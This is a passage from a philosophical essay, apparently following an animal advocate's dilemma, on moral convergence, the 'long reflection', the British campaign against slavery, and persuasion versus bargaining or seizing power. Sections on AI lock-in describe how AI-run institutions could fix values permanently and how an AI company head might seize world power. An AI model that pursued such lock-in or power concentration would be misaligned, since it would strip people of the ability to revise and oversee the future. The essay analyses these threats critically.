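If moral realism is true, reflection has something to converge on, but the right view may be so strange that people are unmoved by it. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong gives a person some motive not to do it. If they are right, people may avoid learning the correct view, much as they avoid lectures on how much to give to charity. Externalists think a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. If externalists are right, everyone might accept the correct view and carry on as before, as many people do who agree that they ought to give more. Patient explanation may not help either. To illustrate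 the difficulty, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

If moral anti-realism is true, there may be nothing to make people's values converge. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sort of brain produces it most efficiently. People also reflect in different ways. Some trust their intuitions about cases, others prefer simple principles, and they differ in how far they will follow an argument away from their initial views.

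Much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, and AI could correct many of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. But they think large differences in values could remain even if every such mistake were corrected. Nobody knows how large, because no group of people has ever corrected all its factual mistakes and then compared values.

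Deliberation can be useful even without full agreement. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, however much those versions disagreed about other things. A long reflection might likewise establish that battery cages are wrong while leaving open whether a hen's pain matters half as much as a person's or a tenth as much. That would be enough for most of what the advocate wants now, but not for MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger purpose. They suspect that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, and that small disagreements could therefore lose most of the value.

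A third reply is that rich people eventually run out of selfish uses for money, so in a very wealthy future even a weak wish to do good might direct most spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this some weight but note that it has hardly happened yet. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year in returns on their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or about 6% of that.

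Realists can also argue that reflection tends to lead toward the truth, because the arguments for the correct view may be better or because anyone who has a pleasant experience may be able to see that it is good. If so, aliens and AI systems with quite different starting points would converge with humans too. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think reflection is more likely to bring together either many kinds of mind or almost none than to bring together humans alone.

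They recommend acting mainly on the hopeful possibility that many kinds of mind would converge, because more is at stake if it is true. Suppose nobody converges, and someone who holds a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime. In their illustrative figures, this improves the future, as judged by that person's values, by about one millionth of the best possible. Now suppose many kinds of mind would converge, and a future in which humanity survives would achieve 10% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then be worth just as much, and they think a person who worked at it could raise it by more.

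This wager suits an advocate who is unsure of her values better than one who is certain she cares about hens. If people's views do not converge, the unsure advocate has little to lose by following her reflection, while the certain one may give up something she thinks worth defending. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rely entirely on most people converging. They think it more likely that a minority will reach the right view and bargain with everyone else.

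### Critics of a worldwide pause

Hanson's objection to the long reflection would apply even if reflection did converge. He thinks irreversible change comes mostly from many small choices that happen to point the same way, rather than from single dramatic decisions. Within a few decades, such choices can transform a society so thoroughly that undoing them would be enormously expensive, even if possible in principle. Nobody decided, for example, that cities should depend on cars. An authority would have to control ordinary life far more closely to prevent this kind of change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war.

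He adds that such a pause would itself change people's values. Generations who had known only a static world of discussion might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, and the pause might last forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to avoid.

Ord anticipated part of this objection. He is wary of a single world government, which could permanently lock in bad values, and would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But such light rules would not stop the gradual changes Hanson has in mind. Ord could accept those changes and forbid only a few drastic steps, such as launching ships to other stars. Humanity would then keep its largest options open while its values drifted, partly for reasons unrelated to argument.

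Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that humanity could even begin the long reflection without first making momentous and irreversible decisions. He also doubts that people can solve moral philosophy in isolation from practical life. In trade and engineering, people who reason badly suffer the consequences, and a society that had suspended both might lose the habit of noticing its errors. Finally, Stocker asks why people who had enjoyed philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

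MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be like. He compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where people may not know where they should end up but know that higher ground will give them a better view. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which fixes the destination in advance, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance as AI far more capable than humans arrives.

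His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. It does not require a pause, so it avoids much of Hanson's objection. But the advocate and her colleague do not know whether such deliberation can be arranged for moral questions, and the essay leaves the concrete design to later work.

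*Why Viatopia is Important* argues that people might agree more readily to an intermediate state than to a full programme of reflection. It describes one way to begin, in which the world holds a constitutional convention and extends it each time the delegates realise there is more to consider. Hanson would presumably ask who decides when the extensions end.

### Making a commitment that others can believe

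A promise to accept the result of a deliberation is easy to make, and the side that loses will be tempted to find fault with the process. The advocate's opponents have more reason to believe her promise if they can check whether she keeps it, or if she would lose something by breaking it.

She can start by publishing what would change her mind. This is fairly easy for factual questions. She might write that she would worry less about lame hens if they showed no preference for food containing a painkiller. Moral questions are harder, because if she could already describe a decisive argument against her view, she ought to have changed it. But she can say that she would lower her confidence by a stated amount if many people who began on her side switched after hearing both cases at length and few switched the other way. MacAskill has reported a revision of this kind. In an earlier book, he put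 the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to the Forethought essay, he moved closer to 10% after meeting some of its arguments, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them further.

Paying for criticism is more convincing because it costs more. She could give a tenth of her campaign's budget to people who will argue against the campaign. The farmers' association should choose them, because she might pick weak opponents without meaning to. This would provide some objections from people who believe them, as Mill wanted.

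Both sides could also agree on the chair, the order of speakers and the voting rule before anyone knows whom these will favour. But no procedure is completely neutral. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a process designed to give people what they want can produce a very different result from one designed to combine their best guesses about what is right. A vote on whether people would like cheap chicken could easily have a different result from a vote on whether it is right to produce it, so choosing which question to vote on is already part of the dispute.

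People will find it hardest to agree on which changes of mind should count. Most would exclude those that result from lies, threats or drugs, and many would exclude those that result from a lonely man's wish not to upset his chatbot. Carlsmith's novel would pass all these tests. The same essay describes a thought experiment in which copies of a person explore strange new ways of thinking while other copies stay behind to supervise. An assembly could add a similar safeguard by keeping some members out of any unusual process and having them question those who return. If the returning members can give reasons that persuade the others, the change looks more like learning. But the safeguard would also block some real discoveries, because the members who stayed behind might be in the position of the Sumerian priest.

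Any limits on reflection should apply to its methods, not its conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many people will accept reflection only if it cannot question their starting point, such as a religion or an overriding concern for human beings. An advocate who will reconsider anything except the importance of hens, or a farmer who will reconsider anything except his right to keep them, has agreed to very little.

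People who fear the result of an agreement can accept it more easily if it expires. MacAskill's essay for Forethought on improving the future gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The advocate and the farmers could similarly agree to a ten-year ban on new cages that lapses unless a second assembly renews it. The farmers would know they could reopen the question, and the advocate would have ten years to find out whether people who had lived without the cages wanted them back. They would need to settle beforehand who chooses the second assembly, since one side may be much stronger by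 then.

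## The British campaign against slavery and the fear that persuasion is too slow

A ten-year ban on cages works as an experiment only if people can still change the rules when it ends. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could soon let whoever holds power make their values permanent. If so, persuasion may be too slow. The British campaign against slavery, which some animal advocates study as a model, took 51 years.

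### From the first committee to full freedom

The moral argument was much older than the campaign. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, whatever their colour, and that slavery broke this rule. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) retells this history for campaigners against animal farming. By the 1770s much of Britain's educated elite thought the slave trade was wrong, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807*. But many of them also thought British power depended on it.

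In 1787 a mostly Quaker group formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. They left slavery itself for later because they did not think they could abolish it yet. They published pamphlets, held lectures and collected evidence from witnesses. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, wrote a bestselling account of his life, and other campaigners boycotted sugar from slave plantations.

Petitions to Parliament in 1788 gathered between 60,000 and 100,000 signatures and mostly appealed to humanity, religion and justice. Planters and merchants sent opposing petitions. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* points out that petitions let many people who could not vote express their views.

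Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* describes how campaigners in Plymouth organised their petitions. Leading townsmen asked the mayor to call a public meeting, where people could discuss whether to petition. These meetings were more planned than they looked. In 1825 John Prideaux, a Plymouth chemist, advised campaigners in the next town to meet privately first, draft the petition and agree on what each of them would do in public.

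In 1791 the House of Commons rejected a bill to end the slave trade. The next year campaigners collected almost 400,000 signatures, and the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords stalled the bill. Revolution in France and a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had made the authorities suspicious of popular movements, and the public campaign largely stopped for about a decade. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807.

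More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies. Jamaica alone had more enslaved people than any British city except London had residents, according to History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020). Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, explains that campaigners had expected slavery to become milder and gradually end once owners could not import new captives. By 1823 they could see this was not happening and began a second campaign.

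The Act of 1833 freed children under six but made everyone else work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices". Full freedom came on 1 August 1838, half a century after the committee first met and 150 years after the Germantown protest.

### Revolts, reform and money

Revolt, as well as argument, helped end British slavery. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled in the winter of 1831–32. When news of the brutal response reached London, some members of parliament called for immediate emancipation to prevent more bloodshed. The scale of the revolt was also evidence of how enslaved people regarded their treatment, whatever their owners claimed.

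The revolts may also have weakened slave owners' opposition to abolition. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, found that members of parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more residents of their constituencies owned slaves in the colonies that rebelled. Leon-Ablan argues that revolts lowered the value of slaves, which made owners more willing to give them up for compensation.

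Electoral reform in 1832 abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", seats with very few voters where planters could install their allies. At the next election, campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition, and more than 200 who made the pledge won seats. But slave owners still had enough influence to obtain £20 million in compensation, equal to 40% of annual government spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing. According to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, the government did not finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015.

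Wider economic changes also helped. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) argues that the Industrial Revolution gave more power to groups with different values and little financial stake in slavery. *Geopolitics and institutional change* (Leon-Ablan, 2026) argues that the Napoleonic Wars were central to the 1807 vote. British victories had added Caribbean colonies with large areas of undeveloped land suitable for sugar, and existing planters may have had reason to fear the competition.

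Historians cannot easily separate these causes. Huzzey says his study of one town's petitioners cannot show how much economic interests, slave resistance and moral concern each affected votes in Parliament. But the moral case against the slave trade had changed little between 1792, when almost 400,000 signatures were not enough to end it, and 1807, when Parliament abolished it. Abolitionists seem to have influenced Parliament's eventual decision more than its timing.

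This is discouraging for the animal advocate. Hens cannot revolt or write popular books about their treatment, and most voters eat chicken, so she cannot rely on a large group with little stake in the outcome. Anthis and Anthis suggest that campaigners choose a large but achievable first goal, as the committee did with the slave trade. They also recommend indirect measures when moral argument is not enough, such as a wartime law that also shrinks the industry. If the advocate hid her reason for supporting such a law, she would be deceiving the people whose votes she needed.

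### How quickly opinion changes

Public opinion can change faster than it did on slavery. In 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for Same-Sex Marriage Matches Record High*. By 2022 the figure was 71%, a rise of about 1.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, a view that 27% of people hold today would have majority support in about 14 years.

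Fortune (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage had slipped to 65% by May 2026, mostly because of Republicans. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) reports that only 37% of Republicans still supported it, compared with more than half about four years earlier. Some of that drop may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican.

A population's values can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones with different views replace them. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested how often individuals change their views, using surveys of the same Americans repeated several times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes they saw in answers to 183 questions were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

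Same-sex marriage must have been one of the exceptions. Somewhat under half of American adults in 2022, say 45%, were children or not yet born in 1996. Even if all of them supported same-sex marriage, and support among older adults had stayed at 27%, total support would have reached only about 60%. Many older adults must have changed their minds. But if the advocate's issue is more typical, she may have to wait for a new generation.

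### How AI could fix values in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that future generations might no longer bring such changes. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such AI, it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not predict whether people will choose to do this.

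Past regimes ended for several reasons. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to make Egyptians worship only one god, but they gradually returned to the others after he died. Other regimes lost power when their subjects rebelled or when new technologies such as the printing press spread new ideas. Similarly, war, revolt, industrial change and younger abolitionists who rejected gradual reform helped to end British slavery. A regime that controlled the whole world with AI might face none of these pressures.

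AI could also enforce a regime's values more faithfully than human officials do. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that digital error correction could preserve the system's goals exactly, and that many slightly different copies could vote on each decision to cancel out random changes. As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI away from any argument that might change the AI's values, so an institution built to protect the right to keep hens in cages would never consider the advocate's case.

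In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes several other ways values could persist. If power were concentrated in one ruler, they would have no foreign rivals and no need to listen to critics. Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. But long life alone might not matter much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

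People might also learn to modify their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and others might do the same under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Those in power could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children. MacAskill points out that a dictator whose subjects had been designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them.

This can happen in stages. A government confident of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

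He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose, for simplicity, that the long-run future will be either good or bad, with equal odds today. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 could typically put the chance of a good future at about 79% or 21%, instead of 50%. On this estimate, later campaigns could still make a difference, but events this century would have made their starting position much better or much worse.

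### Decades of argument and a deadline of years

MacAskill's August 2025 essay cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which then put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he also gives a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will begin within ten years.

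A 20-year campaign that began in 2025 had about a 23% chance of finishing before AGI arrived, according to the Metaculus forecast. For a campaign as long as the one against slavery, the chance was between 10% and 23%. There might not be decades left for debate after AGI arrives, although it would not lock in anyone's values on the day it arrived.

The objection to persuasion is that if argument takes decades to change values, and someone else can set them permanently within years, people who rely on argument will lose to whoever seizes power first.

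A deadline makes seizure more attractive, but only to a limited extent. Suppose only a quarter of the successful debates in the first worked example would finish in time. Debate then succeeds 10% of the time for right values and 2.5% for wrong ones, while seizure still succeeds half the time. With the same scoring, seizure is now better for an advocate who is more than about 54% sure she is right, down from 80%. A shorter deadline lowers that figure further, but never below 50%, so an advocate who gives herself a 30% chance of being right still has no reason to seize power.

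That scoring treats an unsettled question as neutral, but if there is a deadline, someone else may settle it. If the advocate were certain that others would otherwise lock in something terrible, seizing power could make sense even if she had only a 30% chance of being right. But in a dispute with only two sides, one of which is right, her 30% chance implies a 70% chance that her opponents are right. The right view then prevails 70% of the time if she lets them lock in theirs, but only 50% of the time if she attempts a seizure that succeeds half the time.

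### Doubts about the deadline

The advocate has more time if lock-in is harder than MacAskill thinks. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that living forever guarantees neither stable values nor power over others. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. Software does not age, but programmers change what it does, and it tends to stop working properly. He thinks permanent control would require one power to both keep its values stable and conquer everyone else. He finds this remotely possible only if a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which he doubts will happen.

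Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, because a firm cannot reload its founders to check whether their successors have drifted. But they are less certain that AI systems can keep their values than that computers can store a record of those values. Nobody has yet run an AI-based institution for decades, so there is no direct evidence either way. Hanson's examples give good reason to doubt that lock-in would happen by accident, but weaker reason to doubt that a dominant power could achieve it deliberately.

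### Persuading the few people who will decide

If time is short, the advocate could concentrate on the people likely to control advanced AI, as the abolitionists concentrated on the powerful. William Wilberforce, who led their cause in Parliament, was a close friend of the prime minister, William Pitt, and the petitions were meant to put pressure on individual MPs. The candidates' pledges of 1832 were public, so voters could see them and opponents could argue against them.

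A small audience is quicker to persuade but easier to mislead. In the earlier voting example, a majority of 101 people was right 84% of the time, but a majority of five equally reliable people would be right only 59% of the time. The members of a small group may also know each other well and make the same mistakes.

This remains open persuasion if the advocate uses arguments she would make in public and the decision makers also hear from her opponents. Private flattery, or a friendship formed to gain influence, would be closer to manipulation. Even honest persuasion could lead to a seizure of power. If she convinced the head of an AI company that hens matter, and he used the company's systems to impose that view on the world, everyone else would have as little say as if she had imposed it herself.

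She could avoid this by persuading the few not to decide for everyone. Wiblin (2026) summarises an interview in which MacAskill argues that trying to lock in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent. MacAskill also thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any one actor to build it.

### Delaying irreversible choices

People who disagree about hens can still agree that nobody should settle the question permanently yet. This was part of the case for the long reflection, and that agreement may also spread faster than a change in values.

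The largest petition of the British campaign had a similarly modest aim. In 1814 a peace treaty allowed France to resume its slave trade, and campaigners collected 1,375,000 signatures in protest, more than three times as many as in 1792. The government renegotiated that part of the treaty. Huzzey explains that even Caribbean slave-owners could support the demand, since Britain had already given up its own trade. The campaign was also fast because it had a network that abolitionists had spent decades building.

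Countries would still have to trust each other to wait. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that two countries could build military and police AI systems that obeyed a treaty between them, and then inspect each other's systems to check that they did. This would require methods for understanding AI systems much better than anyone can now.

Hanson warns, as he does about the long reflection, that a central power strong enough to enforce the delay could lock in its own values. An agreed delay lets persuasion continue, even if the parties have to bargain over the terms. But if one country or company forced everyone else to wait, it would have seized power, and the others would have only its word that it would give the power back.

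### Leaving room for later revision

A society could also use the tools of lock-in to protect people's ability to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. An AI system that enforced a constitution could also enforce the procedure for amending it. The advocate might accept a constitution that permitted cages if it guaranteed regular votes on them and protected her right to campaign.

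But votes would mean little if those in power could choose voters' preferences. Farmers who designed a generation to feel nothing for hens could let it vote freely every year and never lose. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses as older generations die, and wonders whether moral progress depends on the same process. If it does, a constitution would have to limit how far anyone could shape new minds, as well as how long a law could last. Those limits would also have to prevent the advocate from designing a generation that loved hens.

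Rules of this kind favour neither side's view of hens, so they are compatible with open persuasion. They are not fully neutral, because someone whose religion forbids revising its teachings would have to live under institutions that allow such revision. Hens would also still depend on people's votes.

### Speeding up deliberation with AI

AI might shorten the time a debate takes as well as the time available for it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Finnveden and colleagues quote, describes a future in which simulated human minds experience a thousand years in one ordinary year. At that speed, they could debate for 51 years in about 19 days.

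Everyone else would then have to decide whether to accept the result. If people could question the simulated debaters, examine their reasons over several years and reject the conclusion, this would still be persuasion, but much of the time saved would be lost. If they had to accept the conclusion before they could understand it, they would be deferring to an authority. Using AI to persuade millions of people before a deadline has a similar problem, because a system chosen for speed may use any method that works. The change might not last either, since most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments disappeared within months.

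Arguing faster would also have helped the campaign against slavery only to a limited extent. By 1792 its leaders had good arguments, vivid evidence and hundreds of thousands of supporters, but they spent much of the next 46 years waiting for the political climate to change and overcoming people who profited from delay. These people included planters with seats in Parliament, who would have kept those seats even if an AI system had answered their arguments in seconds.

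## Persuasion, bargaining and seizure compared

Abolitionists had persuaded much of the public that slavery was wrong, but Parliament overcame the planters partly by bargaining with them. Under the Act of 1833, owners gave up the people they had enslaved in return for £20 million. Campaigns often mix argument, bargaining and force, and each affects how far people accept the result and how long it lasts.

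### Rawls on truces, agreement and oppression

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how people with very different religions and moral views could live under one constitution for generations. He did not want them to rely on a truce, or *modus vivendi*. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they tolerated each other, but either would have stopped once it was strong enough to suppress the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Toleration" gives the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as an example of toleration between groups of roughly equal power.

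Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus," in which people support the same basic rules for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because God wants sincere faith, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Both would still support it if their own group became the majority, because neither reason depends on which group is stronger.

Rawls also thought that free people would never all share one complete religion or moral philosophy. A society could stay committed to one only if the state kept punishing dissent, as the Inquisition did. He called this the fact of oppression and thought it applied even to philosophies he respected, including Mill's liberalism.

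These outcomes roughly match bargaining, persuasion and seizure. The animal advocate and the farmers' association might agree on a minimum cage size because neither can win outright, and the agreement would be at risk once either could. If she persuaded the farmers that small cages are cruel, they would keep the rule even if they had the votes to repeal it. If she took power and imposed the rule, she would need inspectors for as long as the farmers disagreed.

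The match with persuasion is the loosest, because an overlapping consensus leaves everyone's religion and philosophy as they were, whereas the advocate wants to change what her colleague values. If she converted everyone to her whole moral outlook, she would have produced the single shared doctrine that Rawls thought impossible without force. She has a better chance of winning agreement on one rule. A Christian might oppose cages because people should care for God's creatures, and a utilitarian because hens feel pain. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, for similarly varied reasons, and governments do not have to punish its defenders to maintain that agreement.

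Not every bargain depends on a balance of power. Kaufman's trade of meat for cheese could continue even if either friend became rich, because both preferred it to no trade. Rawls himself thought that people who first accept toleration as a truce, because war is worse, may come to value it for its own sake.

Force does not always have to be permanent either. The Allied armies that occupied Germany and Japan after 1945 eventually handed back power, and both countries remained democracies. If force can change what people sincerely believe, a group that seizes power might need force for only a generation.

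### Whether force can change belief

John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, published in English in 1689, that force cannot change belief. A ruler has only outward force, he wrote, while true religion consists of inner conviction. Prison can make a man attend church or sign a creed, but it gives him no reason to think the creed is true. Locke thought that a man who worships in a way he believes displeases God only adds hypocrisy to his other sins.

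In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), the Oxford churchman Jonas Proast agreed that force cannot convince anyone directly. But he thought it could help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He observed that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, then study only their own side of the controversy and grow angry with anyone who asks them to examine both. A penalty might make them ask whether their religion was worth being punished for, and so listen to someone who offered them a better one.

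Proast allowed only moderate penalties because he thought cruelty makes its victims detest the persecutor's religion and makes onlookers admire the victims. Locke opens his reply, *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), by treating Proast's admission that severe penalties are unfit to bring anyone to the truth as a surrender, although Proast still defended moderate ones.

Augustine had reached a similar view more than a thousand years earlier. He first opposed forcing people in matters of conscience, then changed his mind during a split in the North African church. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he cited the many people who had returned to the Catholic Church as proof that force combined with teaching could lead people to the truth. Their testimony is weak evidence, because people forced to return had good reason to say they were glad of it.

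Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asks whether Locke's argument would dissuade anyone from persecution today, and judges it "inadequate and unconvincing". According to Ferg and Hall (2022), in *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke’s Arguments for Toleration*, Waldron repeats Proast's basic criticism and thinks that Locke never adequately answered it. Ferg and Hall put that criticism more broadly than Proast did, claiming that a ruler can shape beliefs by controlling the evidence people see. For example, if a state promotes only Catholic teaching, children will probably grow up Catholic. This version is harder for Locke to answer, because controlling the evidence can work without anyone weighing both sides.

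Locke still has defenders. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that his case rests on how badly victims react to persecution, not on a doubtful theory of the mind. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, rejects Waldron's claim that Locke identified with the interests of the persecutors. An Oxford University Press article explains that Locke also answered Proast by saying that penalties cannot produce sincere religious belief. This objection matters a great deal if only sincere belief saves souls. It matters less if the aim is to protect hens, which are as well off if people stop eating chicken to avoid a tax, although people may start again when the tax ends.

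### The Mormon Church and polygamy

The Mormon Church's turn against polygamy suggests that force can eventually produce sincere belief. Mormon leaders had taught that God approved of plural marriage, which set their church apart. Congress outlawed the practice, and in 1887 it passed a law that dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize much of its property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that Mormons should give up polygamy, after a revelation that MacAskill and Moorhouse call convenient. Some members secretly entered plural marriages for years afterwards, and a few breakaway groups still practise polygamy, but most Mormons now disapprove of it.

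Proast wanted penalties to make each person examine the arguments. The American government instead put pressure on the Mormon church, whose leaders changed their teaching, and later generations grew up with the new doctrine. A Mormon born in 1950 could disapprove of polygamy without ever having felt pressure from Congress. Force may therefore fail to change the beliefs of the person punished, as Locke argued, but still change those of his grandchildren. This is only one case, and Mormons might have turned against polygamy anyway as they mixed more with other Americans.

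The change also does not show that polygamy is wrong, since a government that favoured polygamy could have put the same pressure on a church that forbade it. Locke also argued that, even if force works, letting rulers enforce religion would mostly spread error, because rulers disagree about it. If ten countries of equal population each succeeded in enforcing a different religion, and one of the ten were true, only a tenth of the people would hold the true one. Force would help spread the truth only if rulers were better than their subjects at recognising it.

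Proast could answer that only rulers who hold the true religion have a right to enforce it. But Locke had already written that "every church is orthodox to itself", so every ruler would claim the right. Most people in government eat chicken, so if the advocate defends forcing correct views about animals on people, she should expect governments to use that principle against her.

A fair version of Proast's proposal would burden everyone who had not considered both sides, whatever their view. Schools already do something like this. The students in Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's experiments studied meat ethics as part of their course and remained free to disagree with what they read. This kind of compulsion supports persuasion if the teacher presents the case both for and against eating meat.

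### The argument against seeking power

An advocate who thinks few people will ever share her values may want power for herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this with the wager described in the discussion of the long reflection. They compare two possible results of reflection, no convergence and broad convergence among humans, AI systems and any aliens. They set aside a third, convergence among humans only, which they think is the least likely. If there were no convergence, a person who began with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would add about a millionth of the best possible value, as she judges it. If there were broad convergence, she would add as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, and they think a dedicated person can raise it by more than that.

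Much depends on whether one person can raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000. Each person contributes that much on average if 1,000 people together raise it by one percentage point, but a tenth as much if it takes 10,000. It also matters how likely the advocate thinks each scenario is. If she gives broad convergence a 10% chance and no convergence a 90% chance, her honest work must achieve nine times as much as in the example to match seeking power.

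MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can "enormously multiply" their own power, and such people may exist. Suppose the head of a leading AI company could gain a tenth of the world's power. If there is no convergence, and the future's value to her is proportional to her share, she gains almost 10% of the best possible future. Under broad convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future worth 10% of the best possible if it does, so the future's expected value is only 80% × 10% = 8% of the best possible. To do as much good through honest work, she would have to more than double that value. This calculation therefore gives the few people who could seize great power little reason for restraint.

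In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill gives other reasons that might restrain them. People will help with a project that benefits everyone but resist one that takes something from them. Someone who did not know which person she would be would rather increase the total than fight over shares, and MacAskill thinks people should often act as if they did not know. Finally, a person who gains power may use it less nobly than she expects. He admits that these are "not knock-down arguments", and that seeking influence is sometimes right.

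The third of those reasons applies fully to the head of the company. In the first worked example, an advocate with a 30% chance of being right made the expected outcome worse by trying to seize power. Someone able to take a tenth of the world's power would do much more harm if she was wrong. But that risk will not deter a person who is sure of her values, and people who have risen to the top of a large organisation may be unusually sure of themselves.

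### One good ruler against many decision makers

MacAskill also describes a reason to favour concentrated power. Suppose the future will go well only if people make the right decision on each of five issues, such as how to treat animals and AI systems. If different people decide each issue, and each decision independently has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%

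Now suppose one ruler decides everything and has a 50% chance of being right about all five issues and a 50% chance of being wrong about all five. The future then has a 50% chance of going well, even though each decision is less likely to be right than before.

This works only if the ruler's judgment is consistently good or consistently bad. If she has an independent 50% chance of being right on each issue, the chance that she gets all five right is about 3%. The calculation also treats a future with five wrong decisions as no worse than a future with one, although it might be much worse. It also leaves out the chance for separate decision makers to correct their mistakes later. Persuasion can also link the decisions without a ruler, because if many people adopt better ways of reasoning, they may do better on all five issues.

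### Influence that depends on being right

MacAskill advises gaining influence through public argument, and the evidence supports this advice better for facts than for values. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, human advisers did much better when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but in Lyu and colleagues' study, two chatbots that promoted conflicting moral theories did about equally well.

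The advice could even mislead the advocate if most of her audience benefits from a wrong practice. Planters in Parliament did not judge the case against slavery impartially, and people who eat chicken may not judge hers impartially either. If wrong views win such debates more often than right ones, losing one gives her no reason to doubt her view. Still, public argument exposes her to objections that may reveal a mistake a coup would leave hidden.

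### How bargaining benefits both sides

Bargaining can be useful even if it doesn't favour the truth, because no side has to win everything. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if that means removing most habitats. If they fight, each group has a 50% chance of taking complete control, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average.

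They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. If the ecologists think this is 60% as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain. Both gain because they care about different things. Two religions that each want all the land for temples to their own god would have much less to trade.

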